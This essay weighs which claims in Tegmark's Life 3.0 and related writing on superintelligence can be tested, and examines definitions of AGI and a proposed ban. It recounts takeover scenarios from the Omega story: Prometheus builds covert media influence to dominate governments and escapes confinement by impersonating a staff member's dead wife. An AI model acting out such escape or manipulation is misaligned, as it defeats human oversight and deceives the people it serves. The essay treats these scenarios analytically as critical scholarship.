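Great confidence in a claim that nobody can test in practice deserves suspicion, though it is not proof of error, since one can be confident about the pinball for good reasons. When observation cannot correct people, their confidence has to come from the argument, and long arguments quickly become less certain. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will cause disaster, or that it will never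 be dangerous, needs much stronger steps than these or several separate routes to the same conclusion.

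## What Life 3.0 claims, and what could show each claim wrong

Dubhashi's review came out in October 2021, four years after *Life 3.0*. It also covered two books by computer scientists, *Android Dreams* by Toby Walsh and *Artificial Intelligence* by Melanie Mitchell, which he clearly preferred. He quoted Brooks's warning about technology that nobody can tell from magic, then wrote that Tegmark's book "is guilty of several of these deadly sins." He did not say which of the seven sins he meant or which of Tegmark's claims they applied to.

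The charge does not apply to the whole book. Dubhashi himself reports that Tegmark, Walsh and Mitchell all think superintelligence is possible in principle. Other parts of the book have little to do with superintelligence. According to journalist Dan Falk's favourable review in Undark, *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, Tegmark discusses the danger that robot judges would absorb human prejudices. People can check for such prejudices in software that courts already use.

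Dubhashi also thought that Tegmark "seems to suggest" superintelligence is just around the corner. In *Life 3.0*, however, Tegmark calls it a myth that people who worry about AI expect superintelligence within a few years. He writes that most of them think it is at least decades away. Where Brooks's objection applies depends on what Tegmark claims.

### The Omega story

Tegmark opens the book with a short story, which Nautilus also published separately as *The Last Invention of Man*. A team called the Omegas, working inside a large company, has built an AI called Prometheus and made it very good at one task, programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, when it is slightly worse at this than they are but much faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once. By two, version 5.0 has far exceeded their benchmarks, and by nightfall they are using version 10.0.

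The Omegas first put Prometheus to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Prometheus can do about half of the kinds of job there, and the team doubles its money every eight hours until it earns about a million dollars a day. By Sunday night Prometheus has made an animated film. Three months later the Omegas' media company takes in more than $100 million a day, and within two years they have the best computer hardware in the world. They use news channels, online courses and carefully chosen politicians to weaken national governments, until an alliance of their companies runs the planet.

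Prometheus improves itself within a day, but the conquest takes years, largely because the Omegas keep it off the internet for fear that it will escape. Evidence about how quickly AI can improve itself would therefore settle only part of the story. Someone could accept that an AI could improve itself in a day and still doubt that a company could buy up the world's news channels without anyone discovering who owned them.

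The precise times and sums make the story easy to picture, but they also make it less likely. A story cannot be more probable than the least likely event in it. A different outcome will not refute Tegmark, because he does not predict that events will happen this way. In chapter 4 he asks readers to take his plots "with a grain of salt" and says they mainly show that people are "pretty clueless" about what will happen. The Nautilus reprint, subtitled "How AI might take over the world", does not include that chapter.

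### Six claims and their forms

Tegmark does make the claims behind the story, and they take different forms. A possibility claim states that something can happen, and a conditional states what would follow if something else happened first. A forecast states that something will happen or how likely it is. An illustrative scenario describes one way events might go. If events turn out differently, a forecast may be wrong, but a possibility claim or a scenario usually isn't disproved.

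The wording in the table comes from *Life 3.0*. The phrases about takeoff, control and the brain are in passages that Robin Hanson quotes in *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*.

| Claim | Form | What would count against it | Who could observe this, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is "no law of physics preventing us" from building machines more intelligent than ourselves | Possibility | A proof from known physics that no machine can far exceed human intelligence | Physicists and computer scientists, now |
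| The passage to superintelligence could take "a matter of days, not decades" | Scenario that depends on a conditional | Evidence that each round of improvement needs weeks or months, even when AI does the research | AI developers, as AI takes over more of their research |
| The result could be "a single entity controlling Earth" | Scenario that depends on a fast takeoff | A fast takeoff that leaves several rivals in power | Anyone who lives through a takeoff |
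| There are "simpler ways to build human-level thinking machines" than the brain | Existence claim with no date | Nothing, unless someone defines "simpler" and limits the search | Builders of a human-level machine could confirm it |
| Life 3.0 "may arrive during the coming century" | Hedged forecast | Non-arrival, for forecasters who give a date and a high probability | Everyone, when the date passes |
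| "Perhaps life will spread throughout our cosmos" | Possibility | A physical obstacle to travel between stars or galaxies | Physicists and engineers now, but nobody alive today could see the whole process |

### Superintelligence and the laws of physics

Tegmark argues that brains are made of the same particles as everything else, and that only the arrangement of those particles lets a brain compute so well. Since brains exist, physics allows human-level intelligence. He sees no reason to think evolution found the best possible arrangement, and he relies on calculations of how far computers are from their physical limits. Someone could attack this argument today by showing that thought needs something no machine can have, or that no arrangement of matter can be much more intelligent than a human.

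The claim that superintelligence is physically possible is modest, since something can be possible and still very unlikely. No law of physics prevents someone from guessing a hundred-digit password at the first attempt. In his review for New Left Review, Impett complains that Tegmark disregards the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and recognises only physical limits. This is a good objection to anyone who infers that engineers will succeed because physics allows them to, but it doesn't count against the claim that superintelligence is possible.

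Impett also thinks Tegmark moves too quickly from a theorem to a prediction. Alan Turing showed that any universal computer can do any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Tegmark concludes that intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. Impett replies that the two ideas are unrelated, and that many researchers doubt a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. That doubt could be tested, and language models have since learned a great deal about the world from text, though this does not show that text is enough for every skill.

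### A takeoff in days

Tegmark borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape. Higher ground represents tasks that are harder for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks they can do. The sea covered arithmetic long ago and then chess, while social interaction is on one of the peaks. Tegmark adds that the sea may one day reach the task of designing AI. Until then people improve AI, but afterwards machines can do it, "potentially much faster".

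The word "potentially" makes the claim harder to test. In the passage Hanson quotes, Tegmark calls a fast takeoff one of two features that his most dramatic scenarios share, and he says there is a major controversy about whether it is likely. If AI takes twenty years to pass through the human level, Tegmark could reply that he only said a takeoff might be fast. He gives no probability, so nobody can say how much a slow takeoff should count against him.

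But the process he describes can fail before then. Prometheus goes through nine redesigns between nine in the morning and nightfall, so each takes little more than an hour. If each round required two months of training on a large computer, nine rounds would take a year and a half. The system might find ways to shorten the rounds, but developers can measure whether it does, and they have already begun to measure how much AI speeds up their research. If AI did all of that research and the rounds still took months, a takeoff within days would look very unlikely.

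### One entity in control

According to *Life 3.0*, a fast takeoff would make it easier for someone to take over the world, while a slow one would make an outcome with many competing players more likely. The reasoning is easy to state with two quantities. Let *L* be the leading developer's lead over its nearest rival, and let *T* be the length of the takeoff, both in months. The leader becomes superintelligent before the rival's takeoff has even begun if

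*T* < *L*

If the leader is six months ahead, a one-week takeoff would leave the rival far behind, but a five-year takeoff would give the rival plenty of time to catch up. Outsiders can estimate *L* now by comparing different companies' products, although a company may hide its best system, as the Omegas do. Nobody can yet measure *T*. The inequality also doesn't address whether the leader would use its advantage to take control, or whether rivals would steal its methods.

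Tegmark's second argument does not require a fast takeoff. People have coordinated over larger and larger distances throughout history, and he expects better transport and communication to continue the trend. He thinks a world under a single power would probably be a stable Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. He also suspects several superintelligent AIs under competing human owners would not coexist for long, because the owner who seemed to have the strongest one would be tempted to attack first.

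This second argument is hard to test because Life 3.0 does not say how long the rivals would last. If three superintelligences shared power for a century, someone who accepts the argument could still expect them to merge in the next. Nuclear weapons created a similar temptation to strike first, and several countries have had them for decades without one conquering the rest. The comparison is imperfect, but it shows that rivalry and a temptation to attack are not enough to produce a single ruler.

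### Designs simpler than the brain

Tegmark "suspects" that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found. An evolved brain had to be able to assemble, repair and reproduce itself, and evolution strongly favoured saving energy. Engineers don't have to meet all of these requirements. He expects that the first human-level machine will not be a copy of a brain, just as the first aircraft were not mechanical birds.

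This is a claim that something exists, with no date by which it must be found, so no number of failures would refute it. Even if the first human-level AI turned out to be a detailed copy of a brain, as some prominent thinkers expect, a simpler design might still exist.

"Simpler" also needs a definition, because a brain's design could mean only the information a person starts with or also include what learning adds. Tegmark estimates that a person's DNA stores about a gigabyte of information, while the connections in an adult brain store about 100,000 times as much. The same ambiguity arises for AI, since the program that trains a neural network can take up far less than a gigabyte, while the trained network takes up much more. People could therefore agree on every fact about a human-level machine and still disagree about whether it was simpler than a brain.

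### Arrival within decades

Tegmark writes that many AI researchers think Life 3.0 may arrive during the coming century, perhaps within our lifetimes. He also reports a poll from a conference for AI researchers that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Respondents estimated when human-level AGI would become at least 50 per cent likely. Their median answer was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. Tegmark concluded that "we simply don't know". Elsewhere in the book he writes that nobody can guarantee that AGI will ever arrive.

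A claim this heavily hedged is nearly impossible to refute. The individual forecasts are easier to assess because they have dates. But if 2055 passes without AGI, someone who gave it a 50 per cent chance will be no more mistaken than someone who gave a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads and saw tails. The same outcome would be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 95 per cent.

People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. By Tegmark's definition, a system does not qualify if people are still better at even one cognitive task. Showing that a system qualifies would therefore require testing it on every cognitive task, and nobody has a complete list.

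Dubhashi has two more specific complaints about the timing. He says that poll results depend on who is asked, and that later polls of more experienced researchers had very different results from the one people often cite. He also objects to Tegmark's comparison with climate change, which Tegmark says might wreak havoc in 50 to 200 years, whereas many experts expect AI to have a greater impact within decades. Dubhashi calls such comparisons close to irresponsible, because climate scientists have precise projections and there is nothing similar for AI. He is right about the difference in evidence, since a climate projection comes from a model whose parts other scientists can check, whereas a poll only records what people believe.

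### Life across the cosmos

Tegmark thinks he can draw firmer conclusions about the next billion years than about the next century, because in the long run the limits on life come from physics and not from what people happen to understand. This is plausible for upper limits. For example, the speed of light limits how far any spacecraft can travel by a given date, whoever builds it. But this limit isn't enough to forecast how far anyone will travel, because that also depends on whether they want to leave, which we can't work out from physics.

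Tegmark also argues that almost all life that exists will be ambitious, because civilisations that don't expand remain tiny on a cosmic scale. The argument works only if at least one civilisation both wants to expand and can. It also describes most life at some future time, so it gives no reason to expect that humans or their machines will be part of that life.

The claim that life could fill the cosmos is untestable in practice as a whole, because news from the far side of the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years to reach Earth. But people could observe the first steps. Impett mentions Tegmark's idea of travelling to Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light years away, with a sail pushed by a laser. At a fifth of the speed of light, the journey would take 22 years, and news of the arrival would reach Earth 4.4 years later. Engineers can also test parts of the claim, such as whether a sail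 would survive the laser. Tegmark defends a similar position in cosmology, where he accepts untestable consequences if they follow from a theory that people can test in other ways.

### Hanson's complaint

Hanson is as critical of the book as Dubhashi, but for a different reason. In *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* he collects the passages that seem to him to carry the argument and reduces them to five points:

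- Engineers could probably discover a simple design that far surpasses the human mind.
- A team that secretly discovered how to grow much faster would stay ahead of its rivals.
- People have coordinated on larger and larger scales throughout history.
- A world with several superintelligent AIs would be unstable.
- People who disagree should admit that they cannot be very confident.

Hanson says he is "underwhelmed". The point about a team with a secret is nearly true by definition, and it gives no reason to think any team will find such a way to grow. The historical trend towards coordination is slow, so it is poor evidence that a single AI will quickly take over. The points about simple designs and unstable rivals are Tegmark's suspicions, and Hanson says related systems have not usually behaved that way.

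Hanson thinks Tegmark must believe in some undiscovered general method that makes a computer vastly more intelligent before it has learned to do anything in particular. Students, by contrast, mostly learn specific skills and often cannot apply what they heard in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. The closest precedent he can think of is when our ancestors first became able to talk, reason and copy one another. Even those abilities did not appear suddenly, and humans needed roughly a million years to take over the planet.

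This does not make a fast takeoff untestable. Hanson argues from evidence that it is unlikely, which he could not do if nothing could count against it. Whether a claim can be tested is a separate question from whether we have reason to believe it. "It will rain frogs in Cambridge tomorrow" is easy to test, but no evidence supports it. "A star too distant for any telescope consists mostly of hydrogen" is untestable in practice, but we have good reason to believe it because nearly all the stars we can see are mostly hydrogen.

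Hanson's evidence is weak because it comes from technologies that people improved, and Tegmark's point is that the pace may change once machines do the improving. Hanson would answer that a 350-page book should then explain in detail why AI will be so different, and judging by the passages Hanson quotes, Tegmark does not. But Hanson also makes Tegmark sound more certain than he is. Hanson summarizes the book as warning that we "probably face extinction" unless we quickly solve ethics and computer security. In the passage Hanson quotes, Tegmark describes what would happen if people ceded control to a superintelligence before settling what they want from it.

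### What the scenarios are for

Hanson wants a reason to think a fast takeoff is likely, whereas Tegmark only wants to know whether anyone can rule it out. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark says he explores the fastest scenarios first because people who cannot convince themselves that these are extremely unlikely should take precautions. He compares safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

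That is reasonable when the precaution requires little, and Tegmark asks only for a "modest" investment. But many alarming stories are hard to rule out, and nobody can prepare for all of them. Impett calls the argument a version of Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of a huge outcome seems worth acting on. To justify more demanding precautions, Tegmark would need the positive evidence that Hanson asks for.

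Tegmark also defends the scenarios as a way to help readers choose a future. Chapter 5 describes twelve, from a "libertarian utopia" to one in which AI keeps some humans as if in a zoo, and he set up a website where readers could say what they thought of them. He considers it a mistake to ask passively what will happen, and would rather ask what should happen. Experiments can't refute a preference, but choosing a future is only useful if people can reach it, so each scenario depends on factual claims. In the "enslaved god" future, people keep a superintelligence confined and use it to make inventions. A reader may like the idea, but it depends on the confinement holding, and Tegmark himself thinks it highly likely that Prometheus would escape from the Omegas.

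In another passage that Hanson quotes, Tegmark responds to people who have told him they are sure that this or that won't happen by saying it is "wise to be humble at this stage". The same advice applies to his own claim that once a totalitarian state had Prometheus, it would be "virtually impossible" for people to overthrow it. That may be true, but a few paragraphs of imagined surveillance technology are not enough to justify such certainty.

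### How the book describes Brooks

Tegmark divides the people who argue about AI into three main groups. "Digital utopians", such as Google's co-founder Larry Page, expect AGI fairly soon and welcome it. "Techno-skeptics" think AGI is so hard to build that it won't arrive for hundreds of years, so it is silly to worry now. The "beneficial-AI movement", to which Tegmark belongs, thinks AGI is likely this century and wants research to make it safe. He writes that all three deserve to be taken seriously, and he sympathises with Brooks and other roboticists who feel that newspapers have unfairly demonised them.

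Tegmark puts Brooks among the techno-skeptics because of a conversation at a birthday party in December 2014. Brooks told him he was 100 per cent sure that it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99 per cent, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%." The passage does not make it quite clear whether "it" was human-level AGI or something beyond that. Tegmark also defines the group by the claim "not for hundreds of years", which is much stronger than "not in your lifetime".

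Brooks's prediction is easier to refute than anything Tegmark says about timing, because it has a deadline, even if nobody knows the date, and a failure could not be explained away. By Popper's standard it is a good, risky prediction. But like Brooks's prediction of a gradual arrival, it is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows the properties of AGI.

The label "techno-skeptic" describes Brooks's forecast but not his 2017 argument, which was about what people can know. Someone who expected AGI within ten years could accept that argument. Tegmark could not have answered it in Life 3.0, which came out about two weeks before Brooks's essay.

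### Where Brooks's objection applies

The Omega story contains at least two of Brooks's other sins. One is the "Hollywood scenario", in which a single astonishing machine appears in a world otherwise just like ours. Tegmark admits in a footnote that he assumed the economy and technology of 2017 "for simplicity", although most researchers guessed that human-level AI was at least decades away. Another is underestimating how long new technology takes to come into use. The Omegas' companies replace most workers in farming, mining, transport and manufacturing within years, although Brooks's examples of GPS and factory controllers suggest that such changes are slow. Both are good reasons to think the story unlikely, but they don't make it unfalsifiable.

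Brooks's warning about magic fits best where Tegmark stops describing methods. Tegmark writes that a confined superintelligence may escape by a method people "can't currently imagine", and that it could invent more effective weapons than humans can think of. Blocking every known escape route would not refute the first claim, since it concerns methods nobody has imagined. But Tegmark also describes a particular escape, in which Prometheus imitates a team member's dead wife and persuades him to switch on a camera. People can test, without a superintelligence, whether a convincing imitation of a loved one makes someone break a security rule.

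Of the six claims, only the one about simpler designs is worded so that no observation could refute it. "There is a simpler way to build a kettle" would be just as hard to refute, even though everyone understands kettles, so the difficulty doesn't come from how advanced the technology is. The forecast of arrival within a century is almost as hard to refute, because Tegmark writes "may" and gives no probability of his own. More careful wording would make both claims easier to test, which Brooks's argument implies is impossible.

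Brooks's objection doesn't apply to the claim about physics, which concerns laws that people already know. It also doesn't apply to the conditions for a fast takeoff and a single winner, since developers can time their rounds of research and outsiders can compare the leading companies. The cosmic claim is a problem for his reasoning because it concerns the most distant technology in the book but has some of the clearest limits, such as the time light takes to cross the galaxy, which no intelligence can shorten.

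## How vague descriptions of capability protect a claim from failure

Tegmark's claim about designs simpler than the brain is hard to refute because he does not say what "simpler" means. Descriptions of what a superintelligence could do often have the same weakness. Some authors do not say how much better than people the machine would be, or at which tasks. Others give it new abilities in the middle of an argument, or offer so many ways to reach the same outcome that ruling one out hardly matters.

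### Missing thresholds and missing tasks

The phrase "far smarter than us" sets no threshold. Suppose that in 2035 a machine makes scientific discoveries at twice the rate of the best human laboratory. Someone who predicted a machine far smarter than us can say that twice the rate is enough to qualify, and someone who predicted the opposite can say it isn't. Both think they were right, even though they agree about everything the machine has done.

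Adding a number to a claim about capability does not make it testable if the number has no unit. According to AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2045 people would multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. Nobody knows what a person with even twice today's effective intelligence could do, so nobody could tell a billionfold increase from a thousandfold one.

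"General" is vague in a different way, because it doesn't specify which tasks count. AI Myths points out that if superintelligence only means exceeding people at something, pocket calculators and drug-sniffing dogs already qualify. Bostrom avoids this by requiring a machine to do much better than the best human minds across "many very general cognitive domains". Another version of his definition requires this in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but could not teach a class of six-year-olds might satisfy the first version but not the second.

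Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. The psychologist Gary Marcus defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Another definition requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which many authors would call superintelligence. Two forecasters who both expect AGI in 2030 may therefore be making very different predictions.

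### Suitcase words

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used the term "suitcase words" for words that carry many meanings. Brooks made them the fourth of his seven sins. His main example is "learning", because learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune or the way around a city. He lists 22 verbs that researchers have applied to machines, including "plan", "imagine" and "understand". For each one, he says, research papers cover a small part of what the word means for people, but readers assume that the machine has the rest as well.

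A suitcase word, which carries several meanings, protects a claim when its meaning changes between the evidence and the conclusion. For example, software that works out delivery routes can plan in one sense, but the claim that machines will plan to deceive their owners uses "plan" in another. If a critic objects that no machine plans in the second sense, defenders of the claim will reply that machines have been planning for decades, using the word in the first sense.

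"Intelligence" may have more meanings than any other word used to describe capability. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. No scientific measure puts them in order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is hopeless at most things humans find easy.

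He is right that no single scale exists, but some comparisons do not need one. Let *mᵢ* be a machine's score on task *i* and *hᵢ* the best human score. If

*mᵢ* ≥ *hᵢ* for every task *i*, and *mᵢ* > *hᵢ* for at least one

then the machine is ahead however much weight anyone gives to each task. Tegmark makes the same point in *Life 3.0*, where he too rejects the idea of measuring intelligence with a single number such as IQ.

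Kelly himself relies on this kind of comparison when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better." If "smarter than humans" were meaningless, he could not make that prediction, which a single machine could refute. He bases it on a rule of engineering that nobody can make a device that is best at everything, and he notes that after 200 years of industry no one machine beats an average person at every physical task.

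His objection is stronger when a machine is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, because whether it is smarter overall then depends on how much each task counts. People who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the leading theory of human abilities places a general factor above the separate ones. But that theory describes people, and machines may have quite different strengths and weaknesses.

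### Abilities added as the argument needs them

Someone might claim that a superintelligence would cure cancer within a week. Kelly answers that experiments on living cells take time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. If the other person says that the machine would simulate the cells, Kelly replies that a simulation can only run faster than real cells by leaving something out, and that people would still have to check it against real cells.

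The other person could now say which processes the machine would simulate and how accurately. That would be a claim about biology and computing that biologists could dispute. Or the person could say that the machine would be clever enough to get round the problem. That answer ends the discussion because it would work equally well against any objection.

The machine began as a very good medical researcher, but by this point it has become something that can do whatever the argument requires. Brooks encountered the same shift when people told him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. One way to prevent this is to list the machine's abilities before anyone raises an objection. If the list includes "does a year of a large laboratory's theoretical work in a day", a critic can show that some cures would still take years. Anyone can then add an ability, but they would be defending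 a new claim.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, accepts in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that people are right to be sceptical when someone attributes "Godlike capabilities" to a machine. He would split the claim into two questions, whether a "recipe for ruin" exists, meaning a cheap and easy way to destroy the world, and whether a superintelligence could discover it. The first depends on physics and on what people can already make, so scientists can discuss it without imagining any machine. The second remains hard, but nobody can settle both questions by calling the machine godlike.

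### Many routes to the same outcome

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes several ways superintelligence might arise, including detailed copies of human brains running on computers, and several ways it might lead to disaster. In an online discussion, one reader complained that this made the theory unfalsifiable, because a critic who ruled out one route to extinction would face another, and no amount of evidence would ever be enough.

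Another participant replied that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways. Engineers who prevent one fatal defect still have to worry about others, but nobody concludes that safety engineering is unfalsifiable.

Some arithmetic helps to show who is right. Suppose there are *n* independent routes to a disaster and each has probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

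With ten independent routes at 10 per cent each, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. If a critic closes one route, the chance falls to 61 per cent, and if the critic closes five, it falls to 41 per cent. So evidence counts against a list of routes, though slowly, if the list stays the same. If the author adds a similar route whenever a critic closes one, the chance stays at 65 per cent, and the reader's complaint is justified.

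The comparison with aircraft shows that a theory can describe many routes to failure and still be falsifiable, but not that the evidence is equally good in both cases. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break, investigate crashes and count accidents per million flights. The reader who had complained made a similar point, that people could explode one nuclear weapon in a desert and work out what hundreds would do to cities, but they cannot safely build a superintelligence to see what it does.

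A critic can sometimes do better by attacking a step that all the routes share. A third participant reduced the case for worry to three premises, including that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. A proof that some method would make one safe would count against every story of disaster that depends on that premise. A defender of Bostrom conceded that his book would have been more impressive if it had made bold predictions about the near future that then came true.

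### How sceptics move the threshold

Sceptics can protect their claims in the same ways. People tend to treat a task as a mark of intelligence until a computer can do it, then decide it never was. AI Myths calls this the "AI effect" and quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." If intelligence is defined like that, the claim that no machine will ever have it cannot be proved wrong.

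"Real understanding" is especially easy to redefine. In 2017 Brooks described systems that could correctly label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. He wrote that they had no chance of answering questions such as what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. This was a fair test because he said in advance what the systems were missing. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. Someone who used that test can accept that machines have gained some understanding or name a harder test, but if they only say that the machine still doesn't *really* understand, nobody can check that claim.

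Changing a test is sometimes legitimate. Many people once thought that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it did not, so they were right to look for a better test. The honest way to do this is to name the next test before a machine passes it and to say what passing would show.

Kurzweil predicted that AI would pass a valid Turing test by 2029, meaning that a machine would convince a judge in a written conversation that it was human. The website AI Myths responds that passing the test in any form would most likely show only that someone had designed the machine to deceive judges. It is better to make this objection before a machine passes than afterwards. But the website offers no other test of human-level intelligence, so a reader cannot tell what would change its authors' minds.

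In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" scepticism that does not dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete or deny that they can do what they plainly can. It also does not assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. With that assumption, no machine's performance could prove a sceptic wrong, because the sceptic could always say that the mysterious ingredient was missing.

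### Attempts at an exact definition

Tegmark's definitions refer to "complex goals" and to intelligence far beyond the human level. They are useful for explaining the idea, but they don't specify which goals count or how far beyond the human level a system must be. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is a little more careful. He requires a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, counting only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and people are not already close to the best possible performance. This excludes noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, while poetry is a borderline case.

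Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went much further and wrote a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they measure how well an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, does across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent rewards for its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^−K(μ), so simple environments count far more than complicated ones. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

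This measure needs no list of tasks, because it includes everything computable. Its scale also extends above the human level, so "far smarter than us" could be stated as a difference between two scores. But nobody can compute it. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. People can therefore keep finding shorter programs without, in general, knowing when they have found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are.

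The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on making good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The choice of weights can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 1/8 and a complicated one with a weight of 1/64. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complicated one, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A's weighted total is about 0.114 and B's is about 0.077, but if both environments had a weight of 1, B would lead by 1.4 to 1.0.

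Researchers at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in 2023 and compared AI with people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes their higher levels of general AI:

| Level | Performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 2, Competent | As good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

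The percentiles supply the missing threshold, but "most tasks" still needs a list of tasks. The levels also classify each system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this split and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten areas of ability taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. A forecast such as "a score of 95 per cent by the end of 2027" would be easy to check.

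But the total hides a good deal. GPT-5 received full marks in two areas and none in another, the long-term storage of memories. Adding up the marks allows strength in mathematics to make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes combining the ten scores in a way that penalises gaps, using a family of averages:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

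With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. As *p* gets smaller, the weakest areas count for more. In the limit as *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5's single zero makes the whole score zero. The same facts about GPT-5 produce both scores, so a forecaster has to choose *p* in advance.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the ten-part definition also leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people.

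Both practical scales also stop at or just above the human level, which seriously limits their use for superintelligence. A machine slightly better than every human at everything would reach Level 5, and so would Tegmark's machines that rebuild galaxies. Legg and Hutter's measure could give them different scores, but nobody can calculate it.

### Superintelligence in law

Lawmakers now have to define superintelligence too. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills to ban it in the United States and Britain. Vague wording protects a forecaster because hardly any outcome contradicts the forecast, but in a criminal ban it puts everyone else at risk by leaving hardly anything clearly legal.

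Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that could overthrow humanity also counts. Since a system only has to match people, this definition includes what most authors call AGI. It also doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "a broad range".

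The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that this would outlaw systems that already exist. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI."

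GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The wording of the trait does not settle whether completing a quarter of the work counts as automating research, and someone could go to prison depending on the answer.

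The sponsors may have meant to cover today's most advanced systems, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has written safety rules. A ban that applied only to undoubted superintelligence might come too late. But a law can apply earlier and still set a threshold. For example, it could cover any system that completes more than half of a developer's research tasks without supervision. A drawback of such precision is that developers would try to stay at 49 per cent or change how they counted tasks, but they would at least know what the law prohibited.

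### Rewriting one claim

"A superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything" has nearly all these faults. It can be made testable, but each change gives something up.

| Wording | What the change gives up |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything. | Nothing yet, but testing it requires a superintelligence |
| The best AI on public sale could persuade anyone of anything. | Any direct claim about superintelligence |
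| It could persuade anyone, in a half-hour written conversation, to reverse their answer to a yes-or-no question about public policy. | Deeper convictions, dangerous actions and longer campaigns |
| It could do this to randomly chosen American adults. | People selected for their resistance, such as trained guards |
| It could do this to at least 60 per cent of them, who would still give the new answer a month later. | The word "anyone", since four in ten may refuse |
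| It will do this by 31 December 2028. | The chance of being right later |

Researchers could test the last version with 1,000 people. The margin of error would be about three percentage points, so a result of 48 per cent would clearly refute the claim, while 59 per cent would leave it undecided. The test would also need a second group that talked to the AI about something else, because some people change their answers without any persuasion.

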